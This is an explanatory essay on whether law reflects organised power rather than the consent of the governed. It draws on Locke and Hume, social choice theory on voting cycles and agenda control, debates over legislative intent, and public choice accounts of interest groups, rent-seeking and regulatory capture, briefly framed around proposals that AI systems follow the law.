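# Does law encode power rather than consent? Public choice, capture and critical legal theory, and what they imply for AI that follows the law

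## What does it mean to say that law encodes power rather than consent?

The consent of the governed is the idea that law has authority because the people subject to it have agreed to it. In democracies, the usual reason given for obeying a rule you dislike is that you or your representatives had a say in making it. Since the late nineteenth century, several schools of lawyers, economists and philosophers have argued that this is mostly false. "Law encodes power" is shorthand for their view that statutes, regulations, judgments and treaties record what organised interests and dominant groups were able to get. The schools disagree about nearly everything else, including whose power the law encodes.

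Much of the argument depends on the word *legitimacy*, which has two senses. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when people believe it has a right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when it actually has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes the two, and a regime can have either without the other. *Obligation* also has two senses. A driver in a dictatorship has a legal obligation to pay road tax, but that only describes the legal system there. Whether she has a moral duty to obey that system, which is the kind of duty consent is supposed to explain, is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) distinguishes the two as obligations "in the law" and obligations "to the law".

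The dispute now extends to AI because some researchers propose that AI systems should follow the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument for this mainly on law's public legitimacy, which it contrasts with the policies that AI companies write for their own systems.

### The kinds of law and the forms of consent

A statute is an act of a legislature. A regulation is a more detailed rule that an agency writes under powers a statute gives it. Case law consists of court decisions, insofar as later courts follow them. A treaty is an agreement between states. Voters influence some of these more directly than others. They help choose the legislators, but they don't choose the staff of the agencies that legislators set up. Judges may hold office for life. Treaties have the consent of governments, which may never have asked voters about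 them.

Consent may be express, tacit, hypothetical or electoral. In the simplest kind, express consent, a person says or signs that she accepts the state's authority, as an immigrant does in a citizenship oath. Few people born in a country have done this, so in 1987 the philosopher Harry Beran proposed that states ask each member to openly accept or decline the duty to obey. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) describes the scheme, those who declined could leave, secede with like-minded people, or move to a dissenters' territory inside the state. Critics doubt that a choice among these three options would be free.

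Hypothetical consent concerns what people would or could agree to, whether or not they have actually agreed. Immanuel Kant granted that states often begin in violence, and he turned the social contract into a test for legislation, which a law passes if everyone subject to it could have consented to it. In John Rawls's later version, political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable people, can endorse. Ronald Dworkin objects that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Hypothetical consent also does not depend on how a law came about. A statute could pass Kant's test even if lobbyists drafted it word for word, or fail it even if a large and well-informed majority adopted it.

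Most people probably have electoral consent in mind. John Plamenatz and Peter Steinberger have argued that voting in elections, or otherwise taking part in them, should count as consent. But people often vote for the least bad option, and many do not vote at all. The libertarian writer Aaron Ross Powell asks, if voting and not voting both count as consent, "then what doesn't count?" Jean-Jacques Rousseau set a stricter standard, which no large modern state meets. He held that citizens must take an active part in justifying their laws and that nobody can represent another person's will. Electoral consent is the easiest form of consent to test against evidence, because it includes a claim about where laws come from. If legislators mostly enact what voters never wanted, that counts against electoral consent but not against Kant's test.

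### Locke and Hume

Tacit consent is consent that a person gives by conduct, without saying so. The classic argument for it is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke assumes that people are by nature free and equal, and concludes that only a person's own consent can put her under a government. A father cannot consent for his son. In his account, people form a political community by unanimous agreement, and by joining they also accept majority rule, because a body that needed everyone's agreement for every decision would dissolve almost at once. Locke's argument therefore requires only that people consented to join the community, not that they consented to each statute.

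Locke argues that people who never expressly agreed to join a society still tacitly consent to its government's laws for as long as they enjoy any part of its territory. Owning land counts, and so does taking a lodging for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway". In his view, tacit consent obliges a resident to obey, but only an express promise makes her a member of the society.

David Hume gave what is still the standard reply in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued partly from history. Almost every government on record, he wrote, began in conquest or usurpation. Even the English Revolution of 1688 changed only the succession to the crown, and it was a "majority of seven hundred, who determined that change for near ten millions". He added that in Athens, counting women, slaves and foreigners, no law ever had the votes of a tenth of the people who had to obey it.

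Hume argued against the idea of tacit consent. He said that a person can consent only to what she thinks depends on her choice, and people born under a government do not think their allegiance does. He added that most of them have no real choice anyway, such as a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Inferring the peasant's consent from his staying is like inferring that a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea.

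Hume also thought that consent was redundant as a ground for obedience. If people ought to obey because they promised to, there must be a reason to keep promises, which is that social life would collapse if nobody did. But that reason supports obeying magistrates directly, without any promise. Hume's own ground for obedience is that "society could not otherwise subsist". He still called consent the best foundation a government could have, but he thought it almost never existed.

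The ship example is not decisive, because people do bind themselves to escape something terrible. A soldier who lays down his arms so that the enemy will spare him has made a real commitment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) notes, following Beran. But the soldier knows that he is committing himself, and Hume seems right that the peasant does not. Even A. John Simmons, a modern follower of Locke, accepts tacit consent only where everyone understands the conduct as consent, where it is clear how to give it, and where dissenting does not bring too much harm on the dissenter. For most people, staying in the country where they were born fails at least the last of these conditions. Simmons concludes that existing states lack the authority they claim, a position called philosophical anarchism.

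### A causal, a distributive and a normative claim

Hume, then, believed that force had made nearly every government in the world, and thought that people should generally obey their governments anyway. There is nothing inconsistent in this. It does mean that "law encodes power" is not a single claim. The phrase runs together:

- a causal claim: powerful groups shaped this law;
- a distributive claim: this law benefits them;
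- a normative claim: this law therefore lacks authority.

Suppose a large manufacturer that already fits guards to its metal presses lobbies for a regulation making them compulsory, knowing that the expense will close several smaller rivals. The agency adopts the firm's draft, and the guards save forty lives a year. The causal and distributive claims are both true here. Yet the owner of a small workshop seems to have no less reason to fit the guards, since her workers are in the same danger whoever lobbied for the rule. Joseph Raz's theory of authority explains this intuition. He argues that a directive normally binds a person if she will act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by relying on her own judgement. The workshop owner already had reason to protect her workers from injury, and the regulation may well be a better guide to press safety than her guesswork. She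 can still object that a slower timetable would have saved the same lives without ruining her, which is a good reason to amend the rule and to read the firm's next draft with suspicion.

Real cases are messier. The economic historian Price Fishback (2005) studied the safety laws that American states passed for mines and factories from 1869 to the early 1900s, to see how far large employers had subverted them. In coal mining, large employers kept the laws narrow, pressed for rules that were stricter for workers than for managers, and weakened enforcement. In manufacturing, however, safety regulation came earlier in states with larger establishments. This correlation does not show that large firms asked for the laws, but it is a reason not to assume that workers must get less protection where large employers are strong.

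The causal claim is also hard to prove, though it is easy to assume because it seems to follow from the distributive one. The railways gained from federal regulation, but that does not show that they were behind it. Historians long held that farmers and other shippers had demanded the regulation as a defence against monopoly. Robert Harbeson's *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* describes this as the generally accepted view. In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko challenged it. According to Robert Bradley's *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko*, Kolko argued that leading executives promoted regulation to tame their smaller rivals and to head off radical movements that might have expropriated them. Kolko's critics answer that he relied on statements railway officials made under threat of legislation. A firm that expects some law to pass whatever it does may lobby for a version it can accept, and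 so shape the law even though it would have preferred none.

The causal and distributive claims support the normative claim only with a further premise about where law's authority comes from. If a statute binds people only because they consented to it through their representatives, proof that an industry bought the statute removes the reason to obey it. The same proof weakens that reason much less if law binds because it keeps the peace or solves problems that nobody can solve alone.

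A law's origins may still matter on the second sort of view, which bases authority on results. Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbour by force and then governs the people there well. Many share his sense that governing well does not give the state a right to rule them. Defenders of results-based authority reply that real annexations bring injustice and disorder, and that our intuitions are responding to this. The reply is fair, but anyone it does not satisfy has a reason to care who made a law as well as what it does.

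The normative claim is also more plausible about a whole legal system than about one rule. On the "fair play" account of obligation, people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe it to the other participants to follow its rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this duty holds only where members can reasonably regard their society as a cooperative enterprise that works to their mutual benefit. Unlike the workshop owner, who lost once, a group that loses nearly every time under rules that others wrote can reasonably doubt that their society meets this condition.

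### Where power can enter

The press guards can also show where power may enter the law. Before any vote, someone decides whether legislators will consider compulsory guards, compensation for injured workers, or nothing at all. A firm with millions at stake will usually put more effort into influencing the statute than customers who stand to lose a few pounds each. An agency then fills in the details and sends out inspectors, some of whom may have worked in the industry and hope to go back. When a court decides whether a warning light counts as a "guard", the firm's lawyers may have argued the point ten times before, while the injured worker's lawyer has never argued it. Power is hardest to notice in the law's categories. If "employee" does not include a woman who assembles parts at home, she gets no protection, however honestly everyone applies the rule.

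Each school concentrates on some of these points.

| School and approximate dates | Point of entry | Main argument | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social choice theory, from about 1950 | Agenda | Voting rules can give different results from the same preferences, so the order of votes matters | No shared politics |
| Public choice theory, from about 1960 | Statute and agency | Voters, politicians and officials pursue their own ends, and small organised groups win | Mainly the market-liberal right |
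| Legal realism, 1890s to 1940s | Judging | Legal rules alone often do not determine what judges decide | Mostly progressive reformers |
| Law and society research, from the 1960s | Judging | Parties that litigate often have advantages over those that rarely do | Mostly the reformist left |
| Critical legal studies, from 1977 | Judging and categories | Law is political and makes hierarchy appear natural | The New Left |
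| Critical race theory, from the late 1970s | Categories | Law creates and maintains racial hierarchy, even when its text does not mention race | The left, out of the civil rights movement |
| Feminist jurisprudence, from the 1970s | Categories | Legal standards often take men's lives as the norm | Liberal to radical left |
| Third World Approaches to International Law, from the 1990s | Treaties and categories | International law carries forward colonial relations | The anti-colonial left |

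Some of these scholars kept the idea of a contract. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of public choice, built their theory on constitutional rules that everyone could agree to. Carole Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* argues that men made the contract among themselves at women's expense, and Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract* argues that white people made it among themselves at the expense of nonwhite people.

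Right and left overlap more than the table suggests. The free-market blog MasterResource credits Kolko, a New Left historian, with the idea that grew into regulatory capture, the steering of regulation by the industry it covers. Robert Crandall's *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, written for the market-liberal Cato Institute, cites Kolko on how railways had won government enforcement of their cartels as early as 1887. The two camps could share this history because they disagreed mainly about the remedy. Market liberals concluded that a state which industries can capture should have less to give away, while critics on the left wanted to change who controlled it.

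## Can a statute express what a majority wanted?

Electoral consent assumes that a majority has wishes that a statute can record. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining individual preferences into a group decision, gives a reason to doubt this, which holds even if there is no lobbying and every legislator faithfully represents her voters.

Suppose three legislators are considering three bills about metal presses. One would make guards compulsory, another would make employers compensate injured workers, and the third would require only warning signs. Ames wants to prevent injuries and thinks signs are useless. Boyd represents small workshops, which could insure themselves against compensation claims but could not afford guards. Cole wants as little regulation as possible, but would prefer the one-off expense of guards to open-ended liability.

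| Legislator | Likes best | Next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Guards | Compensation | Signs |
| Boyd | Compensation | Signs | Guards |
| Cole | Signs | Guards | Compensation |

Ames and Cole prefer guards to compensation, Ames and Boyd prefer compensation to signs, and Boyd and Cole prefer signs to guards. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, even though each legislator's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and the circle is now called a *Condorcet cycle*. None of the three options is a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

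Legislatures usually vote on two proposals at a time and set the winner against the next. With these three legislators, the result depends entirely on the order:

| Opening vote | Winner | Then faces | Bill that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards v. compensation | Guards | Signs | Signs |
| Compensation v. signs | Compensation | Guards | Guards |
| Signs v. guards | Signs | Compensation | Compensation |

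The bill that enters last wins, so a chair who knows the three rankings can get any of the bills through by holding it back until the final vote. This is agenda control, the power to decide which proposals legislators vote on and in what order.

The legislators may anticipate the result. If guards face compensation in the opening vote, Ames can work out that a vote for guards will end in signs, which she likes least. If she votes for compensation instead, it wins that vote and then beats signs. But even if all three legislators look ahead in this way, the chair keeps her power, because each of the three orders still produces a different bill. The chair just has to pick a different order to get the one she wants.

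### Arrow and McKelvey

Perhaps voting on pairs is simply a bad method. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could do better. He considered methods that take each person's ranking of some options and produce a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions he wanted a method to meet, which in plain words are:

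- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of some third option.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

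Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails only the condition about consistency. Most of the familiar alternatives fail the condition about third options. In a Borda count, for example, each voter gives an option more points the higher she ranks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example with fifteen voters and four options in which *z* beats *x* by 52 points to 51. One voter then changes where she ranks the other two options, and *x* beats *z* by 52 to 51, although no voter has changed how she ranks *x* against *z*.

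The political scientist William Riker inferred from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. This goes further than the theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings works for every possible set of rankings, but not how often the sets that cause problems occur. Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings contain too little information, because they do not record how strongly people feel or how much they stand to lose.

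Cycles cannot happen in one common situation, where the options lie along a single line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median voter's favourite then beats every other option. So if legislators disagreed only about how much to spend on press safety, the chair's choice of voting order would not matter much.

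Most statutes deal with more than one issue, however, which makes the problem much worse. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) assumed that voters choose a point in a space of two or more dimensions, such as the strictness of guards and the level of compensation. He proved that unless some point can survive a majority vote against every other, all the points belong to one cycle, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost anywhere to almost anywhere else. Such a point normally exists only if opinions balance almost perfectly around it, which is very unlikely in practice. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to much weaker assumptions about preferences. He added that an agenda can even reach points that everybody likes less than some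 available alternative.

A series of majority votes can leave every voter worse off. Suppose three legislators have £90 million to divide among their districts, each cares only about her own, and they begin with £30 million each. The first and second vote to change the split to 45, 45 and 0. The second and third then vote for 0, 60 and 30, and the first and third for 15, 0 and 75. Finally, the first and second vote for 16, 1 and 0, which wastes the rest of the money but gives each of them a million more than the previous split. All three now have less than they started with.

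Real legislators would presumably stop before then. The agenda setter also needs to know what everybody wants and to prevent anyone else from making a proposal. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller argue on geometrical grounds that majority voting pulls outcomes towards the centre of opinion, making it much easier to move a legislature inwards than outwards. They expect plausible agendas to end in the central area. That leaves an agenda setter some choice, but far less than McKelvey's theorem permits in principle.

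### The school bill of 1956

Riker looked for cycles in real legislatures, and his best-known example is a 1956 bill offering the American states federal money to build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat who represented Harlem, proposed to deny the money to any state that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against segregation. The House of Representatives adopted his amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*), but then rejected the amended bill.

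Riker divided the House into three groups, and Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013) recounts some of their views. Republicans disliked federal aid but supported integration, so they preferred no bill, then the amended bill. Northern Democrats liked the amended bill best and the original bill next. Southern Democrats wanted the money, but would rather go without it than integrate their schools. These rankings have the same pattern as those of Cole, Ames and Boyd. If Riker was right about these rankings, a majority preferred the original bill to no bill, but the House ended up with no bill because of the order in which it voted.

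An obvious objection to Riker's account is that the northern Democrats could have voted against the amendment in order to save the bill, as Ames had. In a second version of the story, Riker answered that their constituents wanted to see a vote for desegregation, even a self-defeating one, and would not let them vote against it. Gerry Mackie examines both versions in *Democracy Defended* (2003), in the chapter "Assuming irrational actors". He points out that when the same issues came to a vote again in 1957, the legislators who had declined to vote strategically against a desegregation amendment did vote strategically against one, and their constituents are unlikely to have become more sophisticated in a year.

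Mackie's evidence counts more directly against Riker's explanation than against the cycle itself. But the cycle was partly a guess, because once the House had adopted the amendment, its members never chose between the original bill and no bill. Nobody knows whether a majority preferred the original. Some northern Democrats may have preferred no bill to one that paid for segregated schools, or they may have expected the original bill to fail anyway. In either case, there need not have been a cycle. Political scientists who have searched the records of Congress for amendments that killed an otherwise popular bill have found fewer than ten likely cases.

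### How common are cycles?

Assuming that every ranking is equally likely gives a rough theoretical rate of cycles. Three options have six possible rankings, so three voters can combine them in 216 ways, of which 12 (5.6%) produce cycles. With three options and a very large electorate, the rate rises to about 8.8%. It also rises steeply with the number of options. In one simulation with 25 voters, it went from 8.4% with three options to 47.5% with ten.

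People's opinions are not random, though, and they often fall roughly along a line from left to right. In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen surveyed the empirical studies published by then, which covered 265 elections, and counted 25 cycles, or 9.4%. This rate is probably too high, because researchers who find a cycle are more likely to write about it. Van Deemen thought the question unsettled.

Better data has since made cycles look much rarer, at least in public elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined elections in which voters ranked the candidates, which lets us work out who would have won each head-to-head contest. They found no Condorcet winner in 2 of 538 American elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian elections, or fewer than one in a hundred overall. Both American cases were close. In one, a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, Yusra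 Arab would have beaten Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon would have beaten Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah would have beaten Arab by 15.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, reached a similar result using a different method. They took surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people had scored parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale, and converted the scores into rankings. The only cycle they found was in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups.

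These studies, however, concern voters choosing among candidates and parties. A committee drafting a statute has few members and may have dozens of possible amendments, so one would expect more cycles. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 online polls, and about 26% had no Condorcet winner, though some of these may be ties. The polls that did have one averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Results also vary widely with the subject. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports an outright Condorcet winner in 86% of a mixed collection of datasets, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. No comparable count exists for legislatures, because members vote only on the pairs that come before them and nobody records the rest of their preferences.

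Procedure can also affect the outcome when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In 2009, voters in Burlington, Vermont, ranked five candidates for mayor. Todd and Volić note that Kurt Wright had the most first preferences, Bob Kiss won under the city's system at the time, which eliminates the weakest candidates in turn, and Andy Montroll would have beaten either of them head to head. Three reasonable rules thus gave three different winners from the same ballots, even though a majority preferred Montroll to each of his rivals.

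### Committees and the power over rules

Many laws last for decades, but if McKelvey's theorem described everyday legislative life, legislatures would constantly replace them. The usual explanation comes from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, whose *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) considers a legislature that votes on one dimension at a time. If one committee handles machinery and another handles compensation, and the rules forbid adding compensation provisions to a machinery bill, legislators vote on the strictness of guards separately from compensation. The median view then wins on each, as Black proved.

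The two results form a stable package. Some majority would probably prefer a different combination, but nobody can propose it. Political scientists call such an outcome a *structure-induced equilibrium* because it depends on the legislature's procedures as well as its members' preferences. Shepsle and Barry Weingast developed the idea in 1981.

The appeal to procedure is a good answer to the prediction of chaos but a weaker defence of electoral consent, because procedures give power to the people who control them. Howard Smith, a segregationist elected by one Virginia district, chaired the House Rules Committee from 1955 to 1967 and repeatedly delayed civil rights bills by keeping them off the floor. Riker added in 1980 that people also vote on procedures. Legislators who keep losing under one set of rules have a reason to try to change them, so the instability may only have moved to the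 choice of rules, which happens more slowly. Until the rules change, anyone who wants a particular statute, including organised lobby groups, has good reason to cultivate the people who decide what reaches the floor.

### Does a legislature intend anything?

Courts often settle doubts about a statute by asking what the legislature intended. Majority preferences can cycle, and a similar problem arises with reasons. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986 using the example of a three-judge court. In the example, the defendant is liable for breach of contract only if she had an obligation not to do something and did it anyway.

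| | Was there an obligation? | Did she do it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, and majorities agree that the defendant had an obligation and that she broke it, yet a majority finds her not liable. This is the doctrinal paradox. She wins if the court counts verdicts and loses if it counts votes on each issue, so somebody has to choose how to count. Christian List and Philip Pettit noticed that a Condorcet cycle has the same structure if we treat a preference such as "guards are better than compensation" as a proposition that the legislators vote on.

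Similarly, a bill can win a majority even if no single reason for it does. One legislator may vote for guards because they prevent injuries, and another because they will ruin a competitor of the largest employer in her district. A judge who looks for *the* purpose of the statute will then have trouble finding one that most members shared.

Frank Easterbrook made the best-known legal use of social choice theory in "Statutes' Domains", published in 1983, before he became a federal judge. Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo quote him as writing that legislatures "do not have 'intents' or 'designs'", because they have many members. He also thought that, because of agenda control, a court could not say what a legislature would have done about a question it never considered, even if the court knew every member's preferences. Suppose, for example, that signs beat guards in the final vote on the press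 bills. A majority of legislators still prefer compensation to signs, but a judge might infer from their choice of such a mild measure that they would have disliked compensation even more than guards.

Easterbrook concluded that judges should generally apply a statute only to the matters its text addresses, unless it plainly gives courts the power to develop the law themselves. According to *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives*, lawyers widely regard his article as a foundation of textualism, the practice of following a statute's words regardless of what legislators may have hoped for. Shepsle took a similar view of intent in his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", arguing that legislative intent is a contradiction in terms because individuals have intentions and a collection of them does not. John Manning's *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015) notes that non-textualists,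 including legal realists, pragmatists and followers of Ronald Dworkin, have also doubted that Congress has any intention about the hard questions that reach the courts.

One problem with Easterbrook's argument is that if agenda control makes the legislature's purposes arbitrary, it seems to make the text arbitrary too, since the text is what won the last vote. A textualist can reply that the text has at least been through the procedure the constitution requires, whereas a committee's account of its purposes has not. That is a respectable reason to obey the text, but it has more to do with fair procedure than with what a majority wanted.

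The law professors Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey defended legislation on more practical grounds, notably in *Law and Public Choice* (1991). They thought theorists had mistaken what is possible in a model for what legislatures do. In their view, rules and customs make outcomes reasonably stable, and legislators act on their own beliefs about good policy as well as on pressure from constituents and interest groups. It follows that committee reports can still be useful evidence of what a statute is for. This seems right, although a report is better evidence of what the committee wanted than of what members who never read it wanted.

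The philosopher of law Richard Ekins regards the legislature as a group that acts intentionally. As The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* explains, he thinks it is a mistake to look for a wish that its members share or to add up their intentions. In his view, legislators share a standing plan to make law by a certain procedure, and each bill is a more detailed plan that all of them can read and discuss. When a bill passes, the legislature's intention is to do what the bill sets out, even if some members voted against it or supported it for odd reasons. Similarly, a group of friends can intend to walk to the coast on Sunday even if one wants exercise, another wants lunch, and a third voted for the cinema.

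Victoria Nourse's *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* gives a similar reply to what she calls "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups make decisions, and that asking about a group's intent means asking what its decisions mean, which requires knowing the rules and context in which it made them. Both accounts work best where the legislators settled the question. If they left "guard" undefined because they could not agree whether a warning light counts, their shared plan doesn't settle it, and a judge will have to.

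Ekins and Nourse seem to have the stronger argument about meaning, and Easterbrook the stronger one about unconsidered alternatives. A statute is usually one of several outcomes that a majority would have accepted, and procedure helped to select it. This is a problem for electoral consent, even on Locke's view that people agree to majority rule and not to each law. Majority rule alone may not determine which law passes, so their consent would also have to cover committee jurisdictions and the order of votes, which few voters have heard of. But choosing one of several acceptable bills is still a choice, and its result can be clear. If the warning signs bill passes, Ames will be right to think that a majority wanted something better, and she will still be able to tell any workshop owner exactly what the law requires.

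## Why can small groups win laws that cost everyone else?

Agenda control lets a few people choose among the laws that a majority would accept, but it does not explain why some of those laws favour one industry at the public's expense. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group gets a law it wants, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing to help. Each member therefore does best as a *free rider*, leaving the work to the others. If most members reason this way, the group never organises.

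Free riding is less of a problem in small groups. If an industry has five firms, each may gain enough from lobbying to pay for some of it alone, and the other four will notice if one stops contributing. Olson's argument implies that small minorities in a democracy will often exploit the majority, even if nobody takes a bribe and every voter is intelligent.

### The American sugar programme

The United States government keeps the price of sugar high by limiting how much foreign sugar can enter at a low tariff and how much American processors can sell. It also lends processors money against their sugar, at a rate per pound that Congress sets. If the market price falls too far, a processor can hand over the sugar and keep the money, so the loan rate acts as a price floor. In 2022, refined beet sugar cost 52.3 cents a pound wholesale in the United States, while the world price of refined sugar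 was 24.2 cents.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published its latest estimates of who gains and loses in GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023):

| | Producers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Total per year | Gain $1.4–2.7 billion | Lose $2.5–3.5 billion |
| Average | $100,000–190,000 per farm | About $3–10 per person |

The per-person figure excludes any of the loss that food manufacturers absorb. The totals come from studies published in 2000, 2002 and 2020. The gap between American and world prices has widened since the first study, so the current cost may well be higher.

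If a campaign to repeal the programme cost $20 million, six cents from each American would pay for it, and repeal would save each of them at least $3 a year. But any one of them would save the same $3 if she kept her six cents, because so small a sum would make no real difference to the campaign. Just learning how the programme works would probably take time worth more to her than a year's savings. A farmer with $100,000 at stake, by contrast, has good reason to know who sits on the agriculture committees.

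But there are about 14,000 sugar farms, so the farmers should have a free-rider problem too. Olson expected the members with the most at stake to bear most of the cost in such cases. The largest 1% of farms, about 140, plant a quarter of the acreage. If benefits are proportional to acreage, they gain an average of $2.5 million to $4.8 million each. Farmers also sell through very few processors. Of the 13 that received a share of the sales limit in 2022, at least 11 were co-operatives or belonged to owners who also had sugar farms. A co-operative can presumably pay for lobbying out of its members' earnings, which makes free riding harder.

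*Two Crops, One Commodity*, by the growers' main association, the American Sugar Alliance, defends the programme on the grounds that processors repay their loans with interest and that the policy is meant to cost taxpayers nothing. But consumers pay through higher prices, and poor households spend nearly four times as large a share of their budgets on sugar as rich ones do. Growers also argue that they need protection from subsidised foreign sugar. But according to GAO, government support provided 42% of American sugar farms' receipts in 2021, compared with 17% in India and nothing in Brazil, the largest exporter.

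The programme has survived decades of official criticism. The Los Angeles Times' *Sugar Price Controls Sharply Criticized* (1993) reported an earlier GAO estimate that the programme added at least $1.4 billion a year to the cost of food. In 2025 Congress made it more generous, raising the loan rate from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound for raw cane sugar and from 25.38 to 32.77 cents for refined beet sugar. The USDA, which runs the programme, called this the first meaningful increase in 40 years. The loan rate acts as a price floor, so raising it matters only when the market price is close to it. Turner's *OBBB Delivers Historic Increase to Sugar Loan Rates* reports that by late 2025 refined beet sugar was selling for only 16% more than the new rate.

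### Rent-seeking

GAO estimates the programme's net cost to the economy at roughly $1 billion a year, which is how much more users lose than producers gain. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that calculations of this kind leave out the money firms spend to win privileges from the government and the money other people spend to stop them. He compared tariffs and monopolies to theft. A theft only moves money from one person to another, but the thief also spends time and buys tools, and his victims buy locks, none of which produces anything.

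Anne Krueger coined the term *rent-seeking* in 1974 for spending resources to obtain a transfer or privilege from government instead of producing something. Economists use *rent* to mean income beyond what someone needs to keep doing what she does. Krueger's main example was import licences. If officials award them in proportion to the size of each firm's factory, firms will build larger factories than they need.

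Tullock later developed a simple model of such contests. Suppose *n* firms want a licence worth *V*, and each firm's chance of getting it equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *X* can expect a net gain of

*Vx*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*.

The firm does best to increase its spending until one more dollar would add exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

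*VX*/(*x* + *X*)² = 1.

If the firms are alike, they all spend the same amount, so *X* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Substituting this gives *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², so together the firms spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

If the licence is worth $100 million and there are two rivals, each spends $25 million. Both would be better off if each spent $1 million, since their chances would still be equal, but then either could gain by spending more. With ten rivals, each spends only $9 million, but together they spend $90 million, nearly the full value of the licence.

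The model probably overstates the waste. Some lobbying gives legislators useful information, and a bribe just moves money to an official (although people may then compete wastefully for the official's job). Firms also spend less when the prize goes to a whole industry rather than to one firm, because each can free ride on the others' lobbying.

### What industries buy and politicians sell

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler analysed regulation as a market in which industries buy and politicians sell. He took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers (ProMarket, 2021). In his view, an industry may want four things from the state: cash, barriers to new competitors, measures that weaken substitutes or encourage complementary products, and fixed prices. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine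 and encourage bread.

Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to competition over cash subsidies, because any new firms the subsidies attracted would take a share. He used this to explain the quotas on oil imports, which he thought cost consumers $5 billion a year, though the industry would have valued $2.5 billion in cash just as highly.

Politicians who supply regulation need votes and resources such as campaign money. Stigler thought that voters would reject the oil quotas in an informed referendum, but they rarely get one. Instead, they choose a representative every few years based on many issues at once. If she refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to replace her, while most of the consumers she has protected will never hear about it. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought it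 pointless to lecture regulators about this, because they would behave differently only if their political support changed.

People now associate the article with regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In an older version of capture theory, a legislature sets up an agency to protect the public, and the industry gradually takes it over. The legal scholar Richard Posner asked in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) why an industry strong enough to take over an agency could not have prevented its creation. Stigler's account avoids this problem, since the industry may have wanted the agency from the start.

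### Why the industry does not get everything

If regulators simply served producers, they would set the price a monopolist would choose. Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, explained why they usually won't. He assumed that a regulator maximises political support, *M*(*p*, *π*), where *p* is the price and *π* the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and grows with profit, because producers are grateful. The regulator stops raising the price when the support she would lose from consumers equals the support she would gain from producers:

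−∂*M*/∂*p* = (∂*M*/∂*π*)(d*π*/d*p*).

The left side is positive, so d*π*/d*p* must be positive too. Profit would still rise if the price went up, so the price must be below the monopoly level. This is because profit hardly changes near its peak, so a small price cut from the monopoly level costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases consumers.

For example, suppose consumers buy 100 − *p* units, each unit costs $20 to make, and support is equal to profit minus 20 times the price:

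| Price | Profit | Support |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (competitive) | 0 | −400 |
| $40 | 1,200 | 400 |
| $50 | 1,500 | 500 |
| $60 (monopoly) | 1,600 | 400 |

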